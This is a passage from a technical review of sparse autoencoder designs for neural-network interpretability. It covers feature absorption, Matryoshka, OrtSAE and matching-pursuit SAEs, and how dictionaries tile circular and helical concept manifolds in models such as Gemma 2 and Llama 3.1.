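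The largest of these experiments used DINOv2 activations from ten ImageNet classes, with about 1,500 images per class. SpaDE had the highest F1 scores across all ten classes, and a score of 1 for four of them (tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump). Some of its latents still fired together across classes, but only in certain pairs, whereas the overlap was widespread in the other designs. Hindupur and colleagues also show latents that pick out the neck, paws, eyes, ears and snout of a springer.

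Each SAE in this test had only 200 latents for 768-dimensional activations. Ordinary SAEs are meant for the setting the LRH describes, with far more concepts than dimensions, so the test provides little evidence about how they perform there. Having about 20 latents per class also made it easier for each design to dedicate latents to whole classes. F1 against the class label can also undervalue more specific latents. If every patch is scored, a perfect snout detector gets a low F1 because it is inactive on most patches of a springer picture.

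### Distance when many concepts overlap

One limitation of these experiments is that the labelled concepts are mutually exclusive. Hindupur and colleagues name two others: SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and a very sparse SpaDE may learn special cases instead of general concepts.

Distance works much worse when many concepts are present together. Suppose each activation is the sum of 20 perpendicular concept vectors of length one. The squared distance between two activations is 40 if they have no concept in common and 38 if they share one. If one activation is used as a prototype, its distance to another therefore barely depends on whether they share a particular concept. In contrast, an activation's dot product with that concept's direction is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent.

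Two later studies tried SpaDE at a larger scale, but both teams include researchers who designed it, so neither test is independent. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared eight SAE designs on a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, and the average L0 was roughly 200. They tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how much the code changed from one move to the next. The best design, a Gated SAE, ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the raw activations. SpaDE did not come first, but the task doesn't measure whether individual latents match concepts.

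Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. SpaDE explained about 62 percent of the variance, while the 25 direction-based SAEs explained between 84 and 96 percent. A mixture model that also divides activation space into regions explained about 55 percent. The researchers set a cut-off of 85 percent for their main analysis, so they used SpaDE only to compare architectures.

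One would expect this result if a language model's activations combine many concepts at once. It isn't conclusive, because the study gives only one figure for SpaDE and a better-tuned version might close part of the gap. Bhalla and colleagues suggest, but did not build, an SAE with several groups of latents, where the latents in each group sum to one, which would match the Minkowski hypothesis.

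## Matching pursuit and Matryoshka autoencoders: concepts in a hierarchy

Many concepts are special cases of others. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark. In such a hierarchy, the specific concept (the child) never occurs without the general one (the parent). The SAEs discussed so far do not account for this, and because they are trained to produce sparse codes, they can learn the wrong atoms.

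### Feature absorption

Suppose a network represents a parent concept with the direction (1, 0) and its child with (0, 1), each in the amount 1 when present. Inputs with only the parent have the activation (1, 0), and inputs with both have (1, 1). An SAE with the correct atoms needs two latents to reconstruct (1, 1). It needs only one if the child's atom is (0.71, 0.71) instead and the parent's latent stays off whenever the child is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, but on inputs with both concepts L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the sum of the latents falls from 2 to 1.41, so training favours the wrong atoms.

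Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption, because a specific latent absorbs cases that the general one should cover. They reproduced it using four concepts with perpendicular directions and an SAE with four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all. When one concept (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the child's atom became the sum of the two directions, and the parent's latent turned off whenever the child was present.

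The same thing happens in language models. An SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a latent that detects tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't activate on the token "short", but a latent for that word does. The "short" latent's atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", but the latent activates strongly enough to contribute about as much of that direction as the first latent usually does. Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent's atom, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

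Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in every one. Changing the size or L0 did not eliminate it. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues examined may be another case, since it did not fire on the prefix "al-" but a different latent did.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE keeps its latents in a fixed order and reconstructs each activation several times, using a longer stretch of the list each time. The shorter stretches nest inside the longer ones like Russian dolls. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

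‖x − x̂₍₁₎‖² + ‖x − x̂₍₂₎‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₍ₙ₎‖²

Here x̂₍₁₎ uses only the first few latents and x̂₍ₙ₎ uses all of them. In the example above, suppose the first reconstruction uses only the parent's latent. If that latent is on for the activation (1, 1), the squared error is 1. If the child's latent has absorbed the case and the parent's latent is off, the squared error is 2. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents by one, but it now makes the first reconstruction worse.

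The design assumes that general concepts are the most useful ones when few latents are available. This is plausible because general concepts are more frequent than their special cases, but a frequent, unrelated concept could displace a rare parent. The order also doesn't show which child belongs to which parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE that makes this link explicit by giving top-level atoms more specific atoms of their own.

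Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and five nested reconstructions, the first using 2,048 latents. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. But it explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72 percent and took about 50 percent longer to train.

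It also scored much higher than other designs on SCR and on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which checks whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class. These gains may mean little. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that when the tests zeroed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On two of four SAEs, SCR fell during training even at its standard setting of ten latents. The same doubt applies to AbsTopK's gains on SCR.

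However, when a short reconstruction can use only the parent's latent, the parent's atom tilts towards the child, much as atoms mix correlated concepts when L0 is too low. Researchers call this feature hedging. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that separate runs will find the same general latents.

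### Conditional orthogonality

Matryoshka training puts no direct constraint on the angles between atoms. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes one, called conditional orthogonality. Let ℓ(i) be the level of concept i in the hierarchy. A dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

dᵢ · dⱼ = 0 whenever ℓ(i) ≠ ℓ(j)

Parents are therefore perpendicular to their children, while siblings may overlap by any amount. For example, "animal" would be perpendicular to both "dog" and "cat", but "dog" and "cat" could have a cosine similarity of 0.6. This makes sense if the "dog" atom represents only what dogs have beyond being animals, so that an activation for a dog contains both the "animal" and "dog" atoms.

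The LRH allows a small overlap between any two atoms. Conditional orthogonality allows more overlap between atoms in the same level but none between atoms in different levels, which limits how many concepts can fit. Perpendicular levels need separate subspaces, so a layer with 768 dimensions could have, for example, three levels of 256 dimensions each, with superposition only within each level.

The definition is based on *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which examined more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in the language models Gemma and Llama 3. The evidence comes from the unembedding layer, which turns the final activation into scores for the next token, and covers only concepts that are single tokens, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026)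 notes. SAEs usually decompose activations from earlier layers.

It is also unclear whether hierarchy makes the directions perpendicular. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, even where it should not occur, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds theoretical arguments for why. Almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a test of whether hierarchy matters needs to compare a concept's parent with an arbitrary concept.

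*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that hierarchies shape the geometry of a model's representations because of how often words appear near one another. The broad branches of a hierarchy separate along the directions in which the representations vary most, and the finer branches separate along directions with less variation. This pattern doesn't require the directions for parent and child concepts to be exactly perpendicular.

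### OrtSAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, also try to prevent absorption, but they discourage overlap between all atoms, including siblings. They add a penalty to the BatchTopK loss, which they calculate by squaring each atom's highest cosine similarity with any other atom and averaging over all atoms. To save time, they compare atoms only within random groups of 8,192. In the absorption example, the wrong atom (0.71, 0.71) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's atom, which gives a penalty of 0.5 before weighting, while the correct atoms have a penalty of zero.

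On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 70, OrtSAE had 65 percent less absorption than ordinary SAEs. It also had 15 percent less feature composition, in which one latent merges independent concepts such as "red" and "square". It reconstructed activations slightly worse than a BatchTopK SAE and slightly better than a Matryoshka SAE.

Under both OrtSAE and conditional orthogonality, parents and children should be perpendicular, but OrtSAE also penalizes similarity between siblings, which conditional orthogonality allows. If a network's directions for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, OrtSAE's penalty pushes the two atoms apart. We can't use the absorption rate to tell which assumption about siblings is right, because absorption involves a parent and its child.

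### The matching pursuit encoder

Overlapping siblings are a problem for an ordinary encoder, which relies on nearly perpendicular atoms. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that matching pursuit, a sparse coding algorithm from 1993, can still find the right latents when the overlaps are confined to small groups of atoms, such as siblings. The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) uses this algorithm as its encoder:

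1. Start with the residual r = x − c, which is the part of the activation still to explain.
2. Take the dot product of r with every atom, and select the atom with the largest one.
3. Add that dot product to the atom's latent, and subtract the dot product times the atom from r.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when r is short enough.

The encoder has no weights of its own. The decoder is the usual weighted sum of atoms.

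Take the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2.6, 0.8), with the offset at zero. The exact code is 2 and 1, since 2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Matching pursuit gives a different one:

| Round | Residual | Dot products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 and 2.2 | First latent becomes 2.6 |
| 2 | (0, 0.8) | 0 and 0.64 | Second latent becomes 0.64 |
| 3 | (−0.384, 0.288) | −0.384 and 0 | No change |

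The first round assigns everything that lies along (1, 0) to the first atom, including the 0.6 that belongs to the second. This happens because the algorithm greedily takes the best atom in each round and doesn't revise how it divided the activation among the atoms. The code reconstructs the activation as (2.984, 0.512), with a squared error of 0.23, about 3 percent of the activation's squared length.

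More rounds don't help here, because the largest remaining dot product is zero. If the encoder selected atoms by the absolute value of the dot product, as the original algorithm does, the third round would lower the first latent to 2.216, and the two latents would approach 2 and 1 over further rounds. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites a proof that the reconstruction converges to the best one the dictionary allows, but this can fail, as it does here, when the encoder considers only positive dot products.

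For comparison, TopK with k = 2 and the atoms as encoder weights would return 2.6 and 2.2, with a squared error of 2.66. But an ordinary encoder can learn the weights (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which would return exactly 2 and 1. Matching pursuit is more useful when there are more atoms than dimensions, because fixed weights then can't correct for every overlap.

### What later rounds can reach

Each round applies a linear operation to the residual, but the residual depends on which atoms earlier rounds removed, and that choice depends on the activation. The code is therefore a nonlinear function of the activation, even before any threshold. This lets an MP-SAE separate inputs that an ordinary encoder can't.

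For example, take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activations (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The activations lie on a line, so no ReLU latent can be on for the middle one alone. TopK with k = 2 also fails, because the diagonal atom's latent is the second largest for (2, 0) and so turns on. Matching pursuit reconstructs (2, 0) completely with the first atom, which leaves no residual for the second round, so the diagonal atom's latent stays off. The same happens for (0, 2) with the second atom, so the diagonal atom's latent is on only for (1, 1).

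This flexibility can also be harmful. If the network's real concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diagonal atom mixes them and represents neither. Matching pursuit will still choose it for the input (1, 1), because its dot product with that input is 1.41, while the other atoms' dot products are 1. These are the same numbers as in the absorption example, where the parent's latent must be off when the child is present. An ordinary encoder has to learn weights that turn the parent's latent off, whereas matching pursuit does so automatically once the wrong atom is in the dictionary.

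### Results on a tree, digits and images

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAE on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven concepts were parents, and three of those had three children each, of which at most one could be present. The researchers varied the cosine similarity between siblings from 0 to 0.9 and compared four designs:

| Design | Parents and children | Siblings |
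|---|---|---|
| ReLU and BatchTopK | Absorption at every similarity tested | Partly recovered |
| Matryoshka | Absorption avoided in some runs | Similarity lost, sometimes negative |
| MP-SAE | Recovered at 0 and 0.3 | Recovered at 0 and 0.3, partly at 0.6 |

At a similarity of 0.9, every design got worse. MP-SAE still kept the levels apart but no longer reproduced the similarity between siblings.

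The comparison gave MP-SAE an advantage, because the other designs had to match the true average L0 of 1.36, while MP-SAE could keep selecting latents until the residual was shorter than 0.05. Absorption helps only when there is pressure to use fewer latents, and that pressure was weaker for MP-SAE. The data also had no superposition, because there were as many dimensions as concepts.

Costa and colleagues also trained SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than four ordinary designs at every L0 tested, with about half as many parameters. With ten latents active per image, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other designs levelled off.

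With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE's early rounds tended to select atoms that looked like whole digits, and later rounds added pen strokes. The researchers describe this as a hint of hierarchy. The pattern is partly a result of the algorithm, which always selects the atom with the largest dot product first. Whole digits and strokes also aren't clearly parents and children, since the same stroke can appear in several digits.

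The atoms in MP-SAE's dictionary overlapped more than those in the other dictionaries, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. The same was true on image models and on a small language model trained on children's stories. One would expect this if sibling concepts have overlapping atoms but rarely occur together. It could also result from how the encoder works. After each round, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just removed, so the encoder is unlikely to select a similar atom next.

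On four image models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, MP-SAE had a higher R² than other SAEs at the same L0. Costa and colleagues then studied CLIP more closely. CLIP maps images and captions into one shared space, and they trained SAEs on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, with an L0 of 5. For each latent, they calculated a modality score:

average activity on images / (average activity on images + average activity on captions)

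Most latents in ordinary SAEs scored close to 0 or 1, so they responded almost exclusively to captions or to images. Many MP-SAE latents scored near 0.5. Costa and colleagues suggest that the early rounds remove what is specific to images or captions and leave the content they share. But a score of 0.5 shows only that a latent is equally active on both. A latent that responded to pictures of zebras and captions about trains could also score 0.5.

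One clear practical advantage of MP-SAE is that users can change the number of rounds after training. More rounds never increase the error if the atoms have length one. TopK's error can rise when k is larger than it was in training.

### The test on Gemma 2 2B

The language-model experiments in *From Flat to Hierarchical* were preliminary and didn't measure absorption. In 2025 a researcher posted a larger test on the forum LessWrong. It compared MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values of about 85 and 265. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens.

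The MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction at both L0 values, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the worst. But in sparse probing, the MP-SAEs were clearly worse than both other designs at detecting known concepts, whether the classifier used one latent or 16. They also had much more absorption than the BatchTopK SAEs, while the Matryoshka SAEs had the least.

MP-SAEs with a variable number of rounds also took much longer to train, about 24 hours on one H100 processor compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. Without a limit on the rounds, training could take more than 100 hours. The rounds have to run one after another, and each takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. A version with exactly 85 rounds trained more than three times as fast and reconstructed slightly better, but it had the same problems with probing and absorption.

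The author recommends MP-SAEs for research on SAE design but not as a first choice for interpreting language models, and says the analysis is not rigorous. The training didn't hold the atoms at length one, and at the lower L0 they became shorter. Subtracting an atom of length 0.9 removes only 81 percent of the residual's component in that direction, so the new residual isn't perpendicular to the atom. This version of the algorithm could explain some of the poor results.

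### Hypothesis, encoder or metric

The probing result probably isn't an artifact of the metric. The test used a large collection of probing data sets, and Chanin's audit found that a similar collection of 113 was the most reliable of the SAEBench measures it covered. Repeating the single-latent test on the same SAE with different random seeds gave an average accuracy of 0.763, with a standard deviation of only 0.001. The audit didn't cover the absorption metric, which relies mainly on first letters and may not represent other hierarchies.

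Artificial data with known directions provides better evidence about the encoder. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 concepts, each with its own direction in 768 dimensions, and arranged 10,880 of them in trees. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. MP-SAE again had the best reconstruction but did poorly at recovering the true directions and detecting when each concept was present. Matryoshka SAEs did best at both tasks. Their F1 for detection reached about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labelled activations.

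They then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increased the interference between concepts. As interference grew, the other designs explained less of the variance, but MP-SAE explained more, even though its atoms matched the true directions less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAE's flexible encoder fits the interference instead of the concepts. This would also explain why MP-SAE did so well on the 20-concept tree, which had no superposition and so no interference to fit. Good reconstruction therefore can't be taken as support for the hierarchy that MP-SAE assumes.

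So the Gemma result counts mainly against matching pursuit as an encoder for activations with a lot of superposition. The evidence isn't fully independent, since Chanin helped develop both the absorption metric and SynthSAEBench. The results also provide little evidence for or against conditional orthogonality. The directions in SynthSAEBench were random and nearly perpendicular, so siblings overlapped no more than other concepts, and the Gemma test didn't measure the angles between known siblings.

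The success of Matryoshka SAEs does not settle the matter either. Their low absorption suggests that it helps to learn general concepts separately from specific ones, but OrtSAE also reduces absorption without ordering its latents. A direct test would estimate the directions of labelled parent, child and sibling concepts in the layer that the SAE decomposes, without using an SAE. Conditional orthogonality predicts that siblings' directions overlap more with each other than parents' directions do with their children's. Repeating the measurements on randomly assigned families would show whether the difference comes from the hierarchy or would appear for any set of concepts.

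## How direction-based autoencoders represent circles, helices and other curved concepts

A concept in a hierarchy still has one direction and an amount. Other concepts, such as a year, a colour or a temperature, take many values, and a network may place those values along a curve or a curved surface, which researchers call a manifold. An ordinary SAE can only add directions together, so it needs several atoms to represent the curve or surface.

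### Evidence for curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find the best-known examples of circular concepts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found one for weekdays, one for months and one for years of the 20th century. In each plot, the days, months or years appeared in order around a circle.

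They then tested whether larger models use such circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts like "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for more curves in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that differed mainly in one value. About 900 colour codes formed a bowl-shaped surface with the hues running around it. Years formed a helix, and temperatures lay along an open line. The researchers then moved activations in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next. When they did this for temperatures, the model's next-word probabilities shifted smoothly among words such as "freezing", "nice" and "hot".

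Those steps were straight lines between neighbouring averages, so the test can't show whether following the curve matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared curved and straight paths at layer 28 of the same model. Steering from Monday to Thursday along the curve made Tuesday and then Wednesday the likely answer, while steering along a straight line tended to make the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours. The researchers also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For ages, it was 5.2 along the curve and 13.5 along the straight line.

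### Seven days or one circle

A model can represent a concept as a circle without calculating by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from that question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to output 14. The sum appeared at layer 18, but the circle for the answer only around layers 22 to 25. In this task, the circle seems to store the input and the answer, while the arithmetic happens elsewhere.

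The points between the days on the weekday circle may not mean anything either. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. It changed smoothly only when they steered at layer 28, close to the output, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked.

Engels and colleagues had suggested that the gaps between days on the circle might encode the time of day, since "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. Steering activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle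 changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that left the day uncertain moved activations towards the centre of the circle, not around it.

If this is right, an SAE with one latent per weekday describes the concept better than two coordinates on a circle would. But weekdays are a special case because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues did not test colours or other concepts with a continuous range. They also note that low sensitivity to steering is not yet a proven sign of a separate state.

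### Sums of curves

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the LRH to cover such concepts. In their additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

with one term for each concept present. Here mᵢ is a point on concept i's manifold, such as a particular colour, and fᵢ places that point in activation space. Only a few concepts are present at a time. If every manifold is a ray from zero, each term is a fixed direction multiplied by an amount, which is the LRH. The researchers use this as a model in which they can prove things and don't claim that networks satisfy it.

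One number, the angle, specifies a point on a circle, but the circle spans two dimensions. A point on a helix also takes only one number, but the helix spans three dimensions. The number of dimensions a curve spans determines how many directions an SAE needs to reconstruct the whole curve.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for an SAE to do so:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of atoms, no larger than the number of dimensions the curve takes up, rebuilds every point.
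- Shattering: each atom covers its own stretch of the curve, and the stretches hardly overlap.
- Dilution: many atoms cover overlapping stretches, several are active at each point, and no small group is enough for the whole curve.

They call the last two tiling, because the atoms cover the curve like tiles.

### A circle in pieces

An SAE can approximate a circle of radius 1 around the offset with n atoms of length one spaced evenly around it, using only one atom per point. The best coefficient for the nearest atom, at an angle θ from the point, is cos θ, which leaves an error of sin θ. The error is largest halfway between two atoms, where θ is π/n and the error is sin(π/n).

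| Atoms | Worst error | Variance explained | Cosine between neighbouring atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 82% | 0 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 98.7% | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 99.7% | 0.98 |

Each doubling of the number of directions used for the circle roughly halves the worst error. The SAE gains accuracy by dividing the circle into smaller pieces, although the circle is no more complicated than before.

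With two atoms active per point, four atoms pointing right, left, up and down rebuild the circle exactly. An L1 penalty still favours using more atoms, because the latents then have a smaller sum at points between atoms. With n evenly spaced atoms, the two active latents at a point halfway between neighbours sum to 1/cos(π/n), which is 1.41 for four atoms, 1.08 for eight and 1.005 for 32. A limit on active latents and a penalty on their sum therefore both reward tiling the circle with separate atoms rather than representing it as a single unit.

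### When an SAE captures a curve

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions. Suppose the concept lies in a space of q dimensions:

- Some group of q atoms spans exactly that space.
- The cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2q − 1) in absolute value. The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix.
- The SAE rebuilds every point of the concept with an error of at most λ.

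The q atoms on their own then rebuild every point with an error of at most a constant times λ.

The first condition assumes that the dictionary contains the right atoms, so the theorem doesn't show that training will find them. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised search that can use atoms in negative amounts. Ordinary SAEs can't use negative amounts, so two atoms can reach only the wedge between them, not the whole of a circle centred on the offset. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reach the whole circle, but any two of them have a cosine of −0.5, which breaks the second condition. Moving the offset could fit the circle inside the wedge between two atoms, but both latents would then have to be on even when the concept is absent.

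### The test on 48 known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues tested which of the three cases occurs in practice by training SAEs on artificial activations. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, for a total of 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from four of these manifolds. They used TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of k from 3 to 25.

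The capture score measures how well each manifold can be rebuilt from only about as many atoms as it has dimensions. The SAEs scored highest near k = 4, where k is the number of active latents. With fewer active latents, unrelated groups of atoms shared each manifold. With more, many redundant atoms fired at each point, a regime called dilution.

Even the best score can't mean that the manifolds were fully captured, because with four active latents for four manifolds, each gets only one. The manifolds take up 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four at once would take about ten active latents. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because all 48 manifolds could nearly have fitted without superposition, with dimensions adding up to about 126. However, the researchers placed them at random, and they did overlap.

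### Five designs on Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each concept, they added atoms one at a time, each time choosing the atom that explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over concepts and designs, the variance explained kept rising well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions the concept takes up. No design captured the concepts with a compact group of atoms, and the researchers classify the results for all five as dilution.

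Individual latents each covered part of a concept. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this research took place, gives an example in its summary *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, in which one latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat. To study how SAEs represent years, the researchers plotted each latent's activity against the year, a plot neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Most SAEs had some latents that peaked every ten years, in years with the same last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

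For weekdays, the researchers sampled points from the three-dimensional space in which the activations vary most and coloured each point by its most active latent. The latents divided the space into regions for different days. The encoders determined the shapes of these regions, which were wedges for the TopK SAE and had flat boundaries for the L1-trained ReLU SAE.

Some of what Bhalla and colleagues count as dilution may accurately describe the model. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model represents numbers partly by patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps, so a latent for the last digit of a year could match something the model uses. The weekday prompts also varied the time of day. In similar prompts, Gupta and colleagues found that the direction of greatest variation corresponded to clock time and was almost perpendicular to the weekday circle. Some of the extra atoms for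 "weekday" may therefore represent the time.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, reports a much tidier arrangement. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, and its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, with 95 percent of their variance in six dimensions. The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, with 10 million latents. Ten of these latents responded to the character count, each over its own range, with two or three active at a time. Together they reconstructed the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near the atoms.

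Replacing the activation's position in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, so the model uses this curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. They found the latents first, without knowing what to look for, but the curve made some steps of the computation easier to follow. In their view, splitting a curve into latents makes the explanation more complex, which they call a "complexity tax".

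### Putting the pieces back together

If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers have to work out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by comparing the directions of their atoms. Bhalla and colleagues object that the atoms for one curve needn't be similar. In the four-atom circle, for example, the right and up atoms are perpendicular, and the right and left atoms point in opposite directions. They instead look at which latents are active at the same time.

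Simple counts of joint activity have a weakness, because two latents may often be on together only through their connection to a third. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring magnets align. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is on and −1 if it is off. The probability of a pattern s is then proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is on in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the dependence between two latents that remains once the model has accounted for all the others. It is positive if one latent being on makes the other more likely to be on, and negative if it makes it less likely.

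Under capture, all the couplings within a group should be positive, because the same atoms are active together at every point. Under shattering, they should be negative, because only one atom is active at a time. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The method ignores the sign, looks for groups of latents with strong couplings, and keeps the groups whose codes vary mainly along a few dimensions.

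On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The researchers don't report how many of the proposed groups were meaningless.

The comparison with atom similarity was small, with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. It tested whether each measure linked latents for the same concept. Cosine similarity failed and the Ising couplings succeeded, but so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is on given that another is. Using only three latents per concept puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage. On the eight-atom circle, each atom has a cosine of 0.71 with its neighbours, so a method that links similar atoms can follow the chain all the way round. Three atoms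 from different parts of the circle don't form such a chain. Engels and colleagues did find circles by similarity, so it can work when the atoms are close together.

Latents can also have a negative coupling without lying on any curve. "Dog" and "cat" latents, for example, may have one because they are rarely on together. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, and Goodfire says it is developing new architectures designed to find manifolds directly.

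### Unstable dictionaries and weak steering

Bhalla and colleagues also use curved geometry to explain a familiar complaint about SAEs, that separate training runs learn different atoms. When eight atoms represent a circle, rotating them all by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged, so two runs could learn completely different atoms and still describe the circle equally well.

But this allows only limited disagreement. Each atom in one set of eight is within 22.5 degrees of an atom in the other, so its best match has a cosine of at least 0.92. With four atoms, the cosine is at least 0.71. The atoms of TopK SAEs on DINOv2 matched less closely than that across runs. Circles alone can't explain this, though concepts spread over more dimensions might. Instability also doesn't require curved concepts, since TopK's atoms varied between runs on Nelson and colleagues' artificial data,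 where every concept was a straight line.

To support their explanation, Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs. The atoms matched poorly, but the codes for points on a given manifold matched well. This fits the idea that the SAEs tile the same curve in different ways. However, we would also expect it from any SAEs that reconstruct the same activations accurately, since their codes must preserve how the points are arranged.

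The other complaint is that turning up one latent often steers a model poorly. On a circle, adding 1 unit of the up atom to the point (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 41 percent too far from the centre. Wurgaft and colleagues found that steering along a straight path, which leaves the curve, produced less natural outputs than following the curve in all four of their language tasks. However, both paths ended at the same point, so the difference came from the points in between. They also steered between averages instead of using SAE latents.

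Curvature also can't explain why SAEs steered worse than difference-in-means in earlier work, because both methods push activations in a straight line. Poorly learned atoms are a more likely reason. Curvature is a more convincing explanation of poor steering for concepts such as age or colour, where a user wants to reach a particular value, than for concepts that are simply present or absent.

### What happens in larger dictionaries

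Tiling could also use up latents that rarer concepts need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among concepts. If concept i occurs with probability pᵢ and gets nᵢ latents, the total loss is

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …

where L(n) is the loss on a concept that has n latents. They assume that the i-th most common concept has a probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and that L(n) falls as n^−β. A large α means that rare concepts are very rare, and a small β means that a curve keeps rewarding additional latents, though only slowly.

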